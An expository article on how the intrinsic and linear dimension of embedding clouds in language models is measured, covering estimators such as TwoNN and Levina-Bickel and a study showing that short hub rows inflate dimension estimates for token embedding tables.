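# The low dimension of concept embeddings in large language models, and what it shows about meaning

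## Clouds of embeddings and the ways their dimension is measured

A large language model is a neural network that works on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Software first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model then assigns each token a vector, called an embedding, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Words with related meanings tend to have embeddings near one another, so researchers treat the geometry of embeddings as an indirect record of what a model has learned about meaning.

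A vector with 4,096 coordinates is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but a set of such points need not spread through the whole space, just as a crumpled sheet of paper can lie in a room without filling it. The vectors for a category of words, or for texts on one topic, often measure as having only a few to a few dozen dimensions. This may indicate that the category or topic has a correspondingly simple form inside the model, but whether it does depends on which vectors the researcher included and how they measured dimension. Several quantities are called dimension, and they can give very different numbers for the same vectors.

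### Embedding tables, hidden states and concept clouds

Every language model has an embedding table, a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "bank" is the same whether the sentence concerns a river or a loan. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector with information from the tokens that precede it. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, and "bank" has different hidden states after "river" and after "savings". Engineers fix the number of coordinates in each vector, or nominal dimension, before training. It is 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, contrast that figure with the much lower dimension of the hidden states that a particular task produces.

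A concept cloud is a set of vectors grouped by meaning. The most familiar kind has one vector for each word in a category, such as "dog", "horse" and "heron", taken from either the embedding table or a hidden layer. Its spread reflects how the members of the category differ. A cloud can also consist of the occurrences of one word across many sentences. Those occurrences all share one row of the embedding table, so there the cloud is a single point with dimension zero. It spreads out only in the hidden layers, where the vectors vary with context.

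To study whole texts, the researcher needs one vector per text. Janapati and Ji use the hidden state of the last token, because in these models it is the only one that can draw on the whole text. They do this for 5,000 prompts from a dataset at every layer, so each layer has its own cloud and its own dimension. Others pass the texts through a dedicated embedding model. A cloud can also hold the values of a variable, such as the days of the week or the years of a century, with one vector per value. The researcher then already knows how many variables generated the set and can check whether the geometry matches.

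"The dimension of the concept *animal*" could refer to a cloud of embeddings for 200 animal names, 2,000 uses of the word "animal" or 2,000 articles about animals, and there is no reason to expect these clouds to have the same dimension.

### Linear measures

Linear measures count straight directions. Take a cloud of $N$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, subtract their mean $\bar{x}$ from each, and form the covariance matrix

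$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}.$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge 0$ of the covariance matrix are the variances of the cloud along perpendicular directions, called the principal components. The first component is the direction of greatest spread, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The share of the total variance along component $i$ is $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$. Four measures of dimension are calculated from these numbers.

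- The **rank** is the number of eigenvalues above zero.
- The **number of components for 90% of variance** is the smallest $m$ for which $p_1+\dots+p_m\ge 0.9$.
- The **participation ratio** is $\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which equals $1/\sum_i p_i^2$.
- The **effective rank** is $\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$, the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares.

Rank is, strictly, the number of straight directions needed to hold the cloud. It is nearly useless for real vectors, because the slightest noise raises it to its maximum. That maximum depends partly on the number of points. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, and Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that $N$ points never span more than $N-1$ dimensions. The seven names of the days therefore cannot have a linear dimension above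 six, whatever the model, and small word sets in general look low-dimensional for this reason alone.

The other three measures weigh the directions by their variance. When $m$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal $m$. For ten such directions, the 90% count is nine. When the variances are unequal, the participation ratio and the effective rank also differ from each other. Suppose a cloud has rank five, with nonzero eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 16. The cumulative shares are 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.75% and 100%, so four components reach the 90% mark. The participation ratio is $16^2/(64+16+4+1+1)=256/86$, or 2.98. The entropy of the shares is 1.30 in natural units, and its exponential gives an effective rank of 3.67.

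The disagreement grows when the spectrum has a long tail. In the right-hand column below, one direction accounts for half the variance and fifty weak directions share the other half.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | One eigenvalue of 50, fifty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 5 | 51 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 4 | 41 |
| Effective rank | 3.67 | 14.1 |
| Participation ratio | 2.98 | 3.92 |

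All of these figures are correct. The participation ratio squares the shares of variance, so strong directions dominate it and a tail of fifty weak ones barely changes it, whereas the 90% count includes weak directions until the total reaches 90%. The effective rank lies between the participation ratio and the rank for every spectrum. Two papers may therefore report "about four dimensions" and "about forty" for the same cloud.

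The number of components also depends on the threshold. For the five eigenvalues above, a quota of 80% gives three components and a quota of 95% gives five. Binnie and colleagues list several other rules in use. One keeps every eigenvalue above the average, which here means two, and another keeps those above a set fraction of the largest. They also describe a permutation test that avoids an arbitrary cutoff. It shuffles each coordinate independently across the points, which preserves the variance of every coordinate but destroys the relations among them, and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the shuffled data. This simple random control is useful because it shows what the method would return if there were no structure to find.

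Two details of the computation can change the measured dimension even if they are not reported in the paper. The first is whether the researcher subtracts the mean. Otherwise, the cloud's offset from the origin counts as a direction of its own. In the example, a mean vector of squared length 84, perpendicular to the five directions, would add an eigenvalue of 84 and lower the participation ratio from 2.98 to 1.40. The second is whether the formula uses eigenvalues or singular values. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, write the participation ratio for the singular values of a matrix. The singular values of a centred data matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so the cloud with eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 scores 4.25 instead of 2.98.

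None of the four linear measures depends on the size of the cloud, so multiplying every eigenvalue by a thousand leaves all four unchanged. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write metaphors about twelve topics and embedded the 9,000 responses, 750 for each topic. Depending on the topic, it took 60 to 110 principal components to reach 90% of the variance, and the first two together covered only 25–41%. The responses about time, most of which compared it to a river, formed one of the tightest clouds, yet time ranked near the top by participation ratio and effective rank. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the little scatter that remained around the river metaphor pointed in many different directions. A concept can therefore have a high dimension even when its instances are all alike, or a low one when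 they vary widely.

### A circle, and why it has two dimensions or one

Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, each at $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ for some angle $\theta$. The variance is one half along each axis, so the two eigenvalues are equal, the rank and the participation ratio are both 2, and the circle's linear dimension is two. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to locate a point within the set, is one, because the angle alone locates any point. Rotating the circle into a space of 4,096 coordinates changes neither dimension.

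The linear dimension of a set can exceed its intrinsic dimension by any amount. The curve with coordinates $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta,\cos 2\theta,\sin 2\theta,\dots,\cos m\theta,\sin m\theta)$ depends on one angle, so its intrinsic dimension is one, but its variance divides equally among $2m$ perpendicular directions. With $m=20$, the 90% count gives 36 and every other eigenvalue-based measure gives 40. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) explain in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* that principal component analysis of a whole dataset finds the correct intrinsic dimension only when the set is flat, and overestimates it when the set is curved. So a set that depends on one simple variable may still need many straight directions to hold it.

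Intrinsic dimension is harder to define for a finite set of points than for a circle. A single curve can pass through all the points if it may twist sharply enough, and then one variable, distance along the curve, locates every point. Binnie and colleagues conclude that a dataset itself has no intrinsic dimension. Only the shape from which the points came has one, and estimators infer it by assuming that this shape is reasonably smooth at the scale of the gaps between points. The assumption at least makes sense for a sample of 5,000 sentences from a practically unlimited supply, but it is much less clear what larger shape the twelve months of the year would be a sample of.

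### Volume growth and the two nearest neighbours

Most estimators of intrinsic dimension rest on how fast a neighbourhood fills up. Stand at a point on a line along which other points are evenly spread, and count the neighbours within a distance $r$. Doubling $r$ doubles the count. On a plane it multiplies the count by four, in ordinary space by eight, and in $d$ dimensions by $2^d$, because the volume of a ball grows as $r^d$. The relation

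$$\frac{N(r_2)}{N(r_1)}\approx\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^{d}$$

holds just as well on a gently curved surface, provided the balls are small enough for the surface inside them to be nearly flat. That is why neighbour counts can find the one dimension of the circle where eigenvalues find two. In ten dimensions a doubling of the radius brings in 1,024 times as many neighbours. Put the other way round, the neighbours of a point in a high-dimensional set lie at almost equal distances from it.

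TwoNN, the estimator that recurs most often in work on language models, reduces this idea to two distances per point. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu=r_2/r_1$. The derivation compares two volumes: the ball out to the nearest neighbour, $v_1=\omega_d r_1^d$, and the shell between the neighbours, $v_2=\omega_d(r_2^d-r_1^d)$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the points have a constant density $\rho$ nearby, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent random quantities, each with an exponential distribution of rate $\rho$. In their ratio $R=v_2/v_1$ the density cancels, and the probability that $R$ exceeds a value $s$ is $1/(1+s)$. Since $R=\mu^d-1$, it follows that

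$$P(\mu>t)=t^{-d}\qquad\text{for } t\ge 1.$$

This is a Pareto law with exponent $d$, which can also be derived more quickly. Given where the second neighbour is, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The probability that it lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre is therefore the smaller ball's share of the volume, $(1/t)^d$.

To turn the law into an estimate, treat the ratios of the $N$ points as independent. Each has probability density $d\,\mu^{-d-1}$, so the logarithm of the likelihood is $N\ln d-(d+1)\sum_i\ln\mu_i$. Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

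$$\hat{d}=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}.$$

The estimated dimension is one divided by the mean log ratio. A mean log ratio of 0.1, which corresponds to a second neighbour about 10.5% farther away than the nearest, gives a dimension of 10. In two dimensions the mean would be 0.5, with the second neighbour about 65% farther away. In a hundred dimensions, the second neighbour is typically about 1% farther away.

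The procedure that Facco and colleagues published is slightly different. They sort the ratios, plot $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$, where $F$ is the fraction of ratios up to $\mu$, and fit a straight line through the origin whose slope is $d$. They also drop the largest 10% of the ratios, because in a test on 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the fit to all the points gave 6.05 and the fit to the lower 90% gave 22.16. Trimming made little difference on better-behaved data. For a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined, the two slopes were 14.09 and 13.91.

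*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) gives the later likelihood version with $N-1$ in the numerator, which removes a small bias, and adds a confidence interval. With 5,000 points, the 95% interval is about 3% either side of the estimate. With twelve points and a true dimension of ten, the standard error is about three even if every assumption holds. Papers that report "TwoNN" may have used either the line fit or the likelihood formula, and the two can give different estimates on data with outliers.

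### The Levina–Bickel estimator

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published a related estimator in 2004, which uses $k$ neighbours of a point instead of two. They consider a ball expanding around the point and model the appearance of neighbours inside it as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently at some rate. The rate at radius $r$ is proportional to the density times $d\,r^{d-1}$, the speed at which the ball's volume grows. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) sets out the resulting likelihood, in which the density is a nuisance parameter, meaning that one has to allow for it but its value is of no interest.

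There is a shorter route, close to the one in *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020). Fix the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th neighbour. The $k-1$ nearer points then behave like random points in a ball of that radius, and for each of them the relative distance $u=r_j/r_k$ has density $d\,u^{d-1}$. The log-likelihood is $(k-1)\ln d+(d-1)\sum_j\ln u_j$, up to a constant, and it is greatest at

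$$\hat{d}_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a word lie at distances 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00. The logarithms of $1/0.80$, $1/0.90$, $1/0.95$ and $1/0.98$ add up to 0.40, so their mean is 0.1 and the estimate is again 10. Levina and Bickel also give a version that divides by $k-2$, which removes the bias in large samples. On these five distances it gives 7.5. With so few neighbours, the difference is small compared with the random error. Binnie and colleagues quote a variance of $d^2/(k-3)$, which for $k=5$ means a standard deviation of about seven around a true value of ten. With $k=100$ the standard deviation falls to about one, but a ball that contains a hundred neighbours may no longer be small.

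This estimator gives a dimension for a single point, called a local dimension, which TwoNN in its usual form does not. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) uses it for that reason, on the vectors of individual model outputs. To get one figure for the whole cloud, researchers have to average the local estimates. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later showed that, if the points are treated as independent, the maximum-likelihood answer is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. Local estimates of 5 and 15 average to 10 by the ordinary mean and to 7.5 by the harmonic mean. In tests by Binnie and colleagues on two six-dimensional shapes, the ordinary mean diverged for small $k$ and the harmonic mean behaved much better. At $k=2$ the harmonic mean of the Levina–Bickel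 estimates is exactly $N/\sum_i\ln\mu_i$, so the TwoNN formula is a special case of the older estimator.

### What the neighbour methods need from the data

Both derivations assume that points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. For TwoNN, the neighbourhood extends only to the second neighbour. Facco and colleagues consider this its main advantage, because density and curvature vary little over so short a distance. The Levina–Bickel estimator requires even spread out to the $k$-th neighbour. Embeddings can violate this assumption even at short range. For instance, a group of unusually short vectors in a whole vocabulary can distort the distances.

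The formulas also assume that the points lie on a single manifold, a smooth shape with the same dimension everywhere, and they produce an estimate even when this is false. If half the points come from a 20-dimensional set and half from a 30-dimensional set, and the two sets stay apart, the TwoNN formula gives about 24. A cloud of texts on "sport" may well mix match reports, transfer gossip and betting advice, in which case any single figure for its dimension is a kind of average.

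When data are noisy, the estimated dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral, a one-dimensional curve, in three-dimensional space and added random noise to the coordinates. TwoNN estimated the dimension at 2.99, with a narrow confidence interval of 2.91 to 3.08. At the distance of the second neighbour, the noise had spread the points in all three dimensions, so the estimate correctly described them at that scale. When Denti and colleagues replaced the two nearest neighbours with the 750th and the 1,500th, the estimate dropped to 0.997.

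Facco and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy: recompute the estimate on random subsets of decreasing size. Smaller subsets have larger gaps between points, so they show coarser structure. If the estimate holds steady over a range of subset sizes, that value is the dimension to report. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, each a vector of 784 brightness values, the estimate was steady at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images. The full set would have given a higher number. Without this check, a TwoNN estimate for embeddings may describe either the arrangement of meanings or the fine scatter around it, and two studies of the same model may disagree merely because one used ten times as many texts.

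### Why high dimensions tend to read low

Having enough points is the hardest requirement to meet. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball, each has on average one five-thousandth of the volume to itself. A smaller ball of that volume around the centre has 1.4% of the full radius in two dimensions, 43% in ten and 92% in a hundred. In a hundred-dimensional cloud, a point's nearest neighbour is therefore almost as far away as all the other points. Halving the distance between neighbours in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many points, which is about a thousand times as many for $d=10$ and about $10^{30}$ times as many for $d=100$.

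Such a cloud has no "small neighbourhood" of the kind the derivations assume, because a ball large enough to reach even the closest neighbours also extends past the edge of the set. In high dimensions, most points are also close to the edge. The inner 90% of a ball's radius contains 81% of its volume in two dimensions but only 35% in ten. There are no points to count past the edge, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than $r^d$ and the formula gives too small a $d$. Erba and colleagues put the start of this systematic underestimation at a dimension of about ten. In the benchmarks of Binnie and colleagues, which used between 625 and 5,000 points, most estimators did well on low-dimensional sets but began to do poorly above six dimensions.

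Neighbour-based estimators can also overestimate dimension, so their figures are not always lower bounds. Binnie and colleagues found frequent overestimates on a family of shapes built from rotation matrices, and they warn that these estimators are known for underestimating partly because researchers usually test them on cubes and spheres. Facco and colleagues report that TwoNN overestimated the dimension of cubes with edges and of Gaussian clouds, and they blame the edges, which others hold responsible for underestimates. The direction of the error evidently depends on the combination of shape, estimator and number of points. A TwoNN dimension of 3 from 5,000 vectors is fairly informative if noise is not the cause, but a dimension of 25 from the same number of vectors might be far below the true value.

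Other methods avoid this problem by making stronger assumptions. Erba and colleagues count neighbours at all distances and fit the resulting curve to the one a perfectly symmetric cloud would produce. On flat test sets with dimensions up to 1,000, this method estimated the dimension to within about 1% from only a hundred points. It assumes that the cloud looks much the same in every direction, and it fails on strongly curved sets unless it is applied piece by piece.

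### The other "intrinsic dimension", of fine-tuning

"Intrinsic dimension" also has a second meaning in research on language models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task, which adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal weights that determine what it computes. One can restrict this training to $d$ adjustable numbers, which a fixed map spreads over all the parameters. The intrinsic dimension of the fine-tuning problem is the smallest $d$ at which the model performs nearly as well as it does after unrestricted training. Janapati and Ji cite 2020 work by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that this dimension is often small, but they distinguish it from their own subject.

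The fine-tuning figure counts trainable parameters and is not calculated from distances between neighbouring embeddings. It is specific to a model and a task, and its upper limit is the number of weights, not the length of a vector. It can also stay constant while the dimension of the hidden states changes. Janapati and Ji fine-tuned Llama models with a method that trains a small, fixed set of added parameters, and used TwoNN to measure the dimension of the hidden states during training. That dimension sometimes fell at the start and then generally rose. The two quantities may be connected, since Janapati and Ji also cite a 2023 study by Emily Cheng and colleagues in which models adapted faster to data whose representations had a low dimension. But that is a correlation between different quantities, and a small number of trainable parameters is not evidence that the words of a category, or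 the texts on a topic, lie on a low-dimensional surface.

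## The dimension of a whole vocabulary

The rows of an embedding table form the largest cloud that a researcher can measure without running the model. The dimension of the whole table is also needed to interpret the dimension of smaller clouds within it, such as the rows for animal words.

### A few dozen dimensions out of hundreds or thousands

Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to every row of several embedding tables, using each row's five nearest neighbours, and took the harmonic mean of the results. They began with three older collections of word vectors, each with 300 coordinates, and estimated a dimension of 24.75 for Word2Vec, 24.77 for GloVe and 13.19 for FastText. As a random control, they drew 100,000 vectors from a 300-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which gave an estimate of 130.3.

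The Gaussian vectors fill all 300 dimensions, so the estimate of 130 is too low. Neighbour-based methods often underestimate dimension, and *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports the same tendency for TwoNN. The word vectors should therefore be compared with 130, and their dimension is a tenth to a fifth of that. Dividing by 300 instead gives 4% to 8%, which exaggerates the contrast.

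The low dimension of FastText's vectors seems to come from how FastText learns them. When Kataiwa and colleagues trained new vectors on news articles and split the text into tokens in three ways, the dimension stayed between 10.7 and 12.0 for FastText and between 24.7 and 27.0 for Word2Vec.

They then estimated the dimension for Pythia, a series of language models that share the same training data and differ in size. The estimate fell from 35 for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 27 at 160 million and 25 at 410 million. It stayed below 40 up to 2.8 billion parameters, then jumped to 78 and 122 in the two largest models, the larger of which has 12 billion.

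Kataiwa and colleagues express the gap between the nominal dimension $D$ and the estimate $\hat d$ as a redundancy ratio, $(D-\hat d)/D$. The ratio is between 97.6% and 98.7% for models with at least 410 million parameters. They conclude that large models underuse most of their coordinates, but add that fine-tuning may use the spare ones for task-specific information. However, the ratio is 57% even for the Gaussian vectors, which have no redundancy. They give no Gaussian figure for the Pythia tables, where $D$ runs into the thousands, so it is unclear how much of the 98% comes from the estimator.

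Their measurements during training are better evidence that the low dimension is real. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the estimated dimension dropped sharply early on and then levelled off. An embedding table starts out as random vectors, so the drop suggests that training arranges its rows in fewer dimensions.

### Whether an intrinsic dimension can set a rank

Kataiwa and colleagues also propose using the estimate in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction $\Delta W=AB$. The engineer chooses the rank $r$, which is the number of columns in $A$ and rows in $B$. They applied LoRA to the embedding table of Pythia-410M, whose estimated dimension is 24.95, and tried nine ranks from 8 to 128, including 24, 25 and 26. For each rank they measured perplexity, a measure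 of prediction error, on held-out text. Ranks below the estimate did clearly worse and ranks above it slightly better, with a sharp improvement around 25 and then a decline. They suggest choosing a rank close to the intrinsic dimension.

There is no obvious reason why the two numbers should agree. Each row of $AB$ is a linear combination of the $r$ rows of $B$, so a correction of rank 25 can move the tokens only within a 25-dimensional linear subspace. Rank is therefore a linear dimension of the changes to the rows, whereas the estimate of 24.95 describes the rows themselves. If a task required the same shift for every token, rank 1 would be enough, however the embeddings were arranged. If the required shifts instead lay along a one-dimensional curve that winds through 40 perpendicular directions, the task would need rank 40.

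A matrix's rank is also different from its number of free variables. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) gives the dimension of the set of $m\times n$ matrices with rank at most $r$ as $r(m+n-r)$. Pythia-410M's embedding table has 50,304 rows and 1,024 columns, so a rank of 25 would still leave about 1.28 million free variables.

Theoretical work on LoRA gives the intrinsic dimension a smaller role. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that the best rank is that of the weight change the task requires, which is a linear quantity, and that a higher rank does harm. Ed-dib, Datbayev and Aboussalah (2024), in *GeLoRA*, connect ranks to TwoNN estimates, but for hidden states and only as a lower bound. The output of a smooth map cannot have more dimensions than the rank of the map's derivative. From this they derive a minimum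 rank for each layer, equal to the increase in intrinsic dimension from the layer's input to its output, or zero if the dimension falls. The rule does not apply to an embedding table, which comes before the first layer and has no input cloud to compare with.

Linear measurements of whole embedding tables do not identify a specific dimension such as 25. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) reports the eigenvalues of GPT-2's centred table, which has 768 columns. A few stand out, and the rest form a broad mass like that produced by noise. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) finds an effective rank well below the maximum in several models and infers that meaning in language models is inherently low-dimensional. That inference goes well beyond the measurement, because a strong common offset or a few dominant directions can also lower the effective rank.

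The LoRA experiment is also weak evidence by itself, since it covers one table and one dataset. A correction of rank 26 can reproduce any correction of rank 25, so a decline just above 25 cannot come from a lack of capacity. Overfitting or chance variation between training runs is a more likely cause. The figure of 24.95 may itself be wrong.

### How short rows inflate the estimate

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, argues that a small group of rows produces most of the growth in the Pythia estimates. In many tables most rows have a similar norm, or distance from the origin, but a few hundred or a few thousand are much shorter and lie together near the origin. Some are padding rows, which correspond to no token in the vocabulary. The short rows form a hub because they are among the nearest neighbours of a very large number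 of tokens.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, vectors with unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, two unrelated tokens whose vectors have length 1 are therefore about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart. A hub point of length $a$ that is also perpendicular to the first token is $\sqrt{1+a^2}$ away from it, which is barely more than 1 when $a$ is small. Such a hub point is much closer to the first token than the second token is, although it too is unrelated in meaning.

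Now let the two nearest neighbours be hub points with lengths 0.10 and 0.12. Their distances from the token are

$$r_1=\sqrt{1+0.10^2}=1.00499,\qquad r_2=\sqrt{1+0.12^2}=1.00717.$$

The ratio $r_2/r_1$ is 1.00218 and its logarithm is 0.00217, so the local dimension estimate, one divided by the logarithm, is about 460. TwoNN gives a high estimate when the two distances are almost equal. Here they are almost equal only because both neighbors are near the origin, so the estimate does not reflect the true dimension of the vocabulary around the token.

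For two short hub points with lengths $a<b$, measured relative to the length of the token's vector, the reading is roughly $2/(b^2-a^2)$. If the relative lengths are 0.10 and 0.12, the reading is about 455. For a token vector twice as long, the same two points have relative lengths of 0.05 and 0.06, and the reading rises to about 1,820. The longest vectors should therefore have the most inflated readings. Quemy confirms this for individual GPT-2 tokens, whose extremely high readings disappear once the hub is gone.

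The hub does not capture every token. Two tokens of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, which is less than 1.005 once $c$ exceeds about 0.495. A token with several others that similar to it, such as spelling variants or inflected forms, keeps them as its nearest neighbours. These tokens strongly affect the result because the harmonic mean gives the most weight to low estimates. If half the tokens in a table have an estimate of 460 and half have 10, the estimate for the table is about 20. If nine tenths have 460 and the rest have 10, it is 84. The estimate for a whole table can therefore depend mainly on how many tokens the hub captures.

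This arithmetic may also explain why the hub affects TwoNN less than the five-neighbour estimate. If a token has one close relative at a distance of 0.7 and only hub points after that, the ratio of its first two distances is large, and TwoNN gives about 2.8. The five-neighbour estimate averages one large logarithm with three tiny ones and gives about 11. For the table of Pythia-12B, Quemy reports 46 by TwoNN and 122 with five neighbours.

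### What happens without the short rows

Quemy first reproduced the estimates of Kataiwa and colleagues for six Pythia models. He then deleted the shortest tenth of the rows from each table, so that they could no longer serve as neighbours, and measured again. In a separate test he kept every row but scaled each to length 1. The estimates below all use five neighbours.

| Pythia model | Nominal dimension | Full table | Shortest tenth removed | All rows scaled to length 1 |
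|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 768 | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 25 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 | 17 | 17 |

Quemy calls the new estimates flat and the earlier rise a statistical artefact. Most of the rise evidently was, but the estimates for the two largest models are still about one and a half times as high as the others. Scaling the rows gives the same estimates, so the hub does not explain the remaining growth. The correction also weakens the LoRA result, because the estimate for Pythia-410M falls from 25 to 9.5, and ranks that low did badly in the experiment.

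Having fewer rows cannot explain the fall. Across eleven tables from different developers, Quemy found that removing a random tenth of the rows raised the five-neighbour estimate by at most 10%. Removing the longest tenth changed it by between −4% and +39%. Removing the shortest tenth lowered it by 41% to 90% in eight of the eleven tables, including those of the large recent models K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-4.7. The short rows in these eight tables also form a cluster, in which at least 94% of their ten nearest neighbours are other short rows.

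Very few short rows are needed for the full effect. In Pythia-160M, removing only the shortest 1% lowered the estimate from 27 to 11. Quemy also ran the test in reverse, deleting the shortest tenth of the rows and then putting back a random quarter of them. This raised the estimate from 10 to 26 in Pythia-160M and from 18 to 78 in GLM-4.7, where the full table had given 71. In Pythia-160M, keeping just the 27 padding rows and deleting the rest of the shortest tenth also gave 26. Yet deleting the padding rows alone changed nothing, because the other short rows took their place as neighbours.

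Scaling every vector to length 1 works because it stops hubs from being closer to a token than other unrelated points are. A former hub whose direction is unrelated to the token's then lies 1.41 from it, like any other unrelated point. Scaling does discard the length of each row, but losing that one variable cannot reduce 122 dimensions to 17.

Three tables behave differently. Gemma-4, a Google model, has rows of equal length by design, and its estimate is 13 with or without the shortest tenth. GPT-2's estimate changes only from 15 to 13. It has no row below half the median length, and its shortest rows belong to frequent tokens. Qwen 2.5-0.5B, from Alibaba, is an intermediate case, with an estimate that falls from 20 to 15. All three models use one table both to read tokens and to predict them, while the other eight use two separate tables. Quemy hypothesizes that training updates every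 row of a shared table at every step, which prevents very short rows from developing.

Qwen 3.8-27B has the most extreme table. It contains 3,924 rows shorter than half the median length, and the shortest tenth of its rows contains the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the others. Removing that tenth lowers the estimated dimension from 754 to 74, removing the shortest fifth lowers it to 62, and scaling lowers it to 34. Quemy does not explain why deletion and scaling give different estimates, so the table's dimension remains unsettled even after correction.

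In GLM-4.7, scaling alone raises the estimate from 71 to 90 instead of lowering it. Quemy traces this to 485 rows that have almost no length and all point the same way. Scaling moves them to nearly the same point, so the tokens around that point have all five of their neighbours there, at almost equal distances. He writes that this lowers the estimate, but equal distances raise it, as his own figure shows. Deleting the shortest tenth of the rows before scaling gives an estimate of 17.

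The cause of the short rows is less certain than their effect. Some may be short because they are padding, which is never trained, but in two small Pythia models the shortest tenth of rows had moved as far from their starting positions as the other rows. Row length also predicts inflation of the dimension only roughly. K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each have about 1,200 rows below half the median length, but the measured dimensions of their full tables are 63 and 25.

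Quemy's paper is a single-author preprint, and no reply or independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. One of his checks also did not reproduce the inflation. He generated artificial clouds of known dimension and added a hub modelled on the real ones, but the estimate for a typical region stayed at the known value, perhaps because most points had neighbours closer than the hub, as tokens with near relatives do. His argument therefore depends on the deletions and re-insertions in real tables.

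*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) provides partial support from a different set of vectors, the rows of the unembedding matrix. This is the table a model uses to score candidates for the next token. Comparing the rows by ordinary distance, Nielsen and colleagues found hubs in all five models they studied. Many were junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and placeholder entries in Meta's OPT. They did not measure dimension or connect the hubs with short rows. In four of the five models, the hubs persisted after the rows were scaled to length 1, so scaling may not reliably remove hubs from every table.

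### The effect of sample size

A random sample of a table can give a very different dimension from the full table. Quemy computed TwoNN on samples from four tables without removing the short rows, and took the median of five draws for each sample size.

| Rows in the sample | Pythia-160M | K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 161 | 47 | 334 | 339 |
| 4,000 | 78 | 172 | 148 | 393 |
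| 16,000 | 28 | 127 | 49 | 161 |
| 64,000 | – | 58 | 20 | 60 |
| All | 14 | 39 | 15 | 40 |

Estimates from the small samples are also unstable. For 1,000 rows of GLM-4.7, they ranged from 16 to 4,470 across individual draws. Quemy keeps all the distance ratios, whereas the original procedure of Facco and colleagues discards the largest tenth, so the two methods' values are not directly comparable.

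The hub probably explains much of the pattern. A sample of 1,000 rows from Pythia-160M contains 2% of the table, so any particular relative of a token has only a 2% chance of being in it. About 280 rows in the table are less than half the median length, so the sample should contain five or six of them, and two are enough to be a token's nearest neighbours. As samples get smaller and close relatives drop out, more tokens have their nearest neighbours in the hub. None of the four series levels off as the sample grows, and Facco and colleagues look for that levelling off before they accept a value as the dimension.

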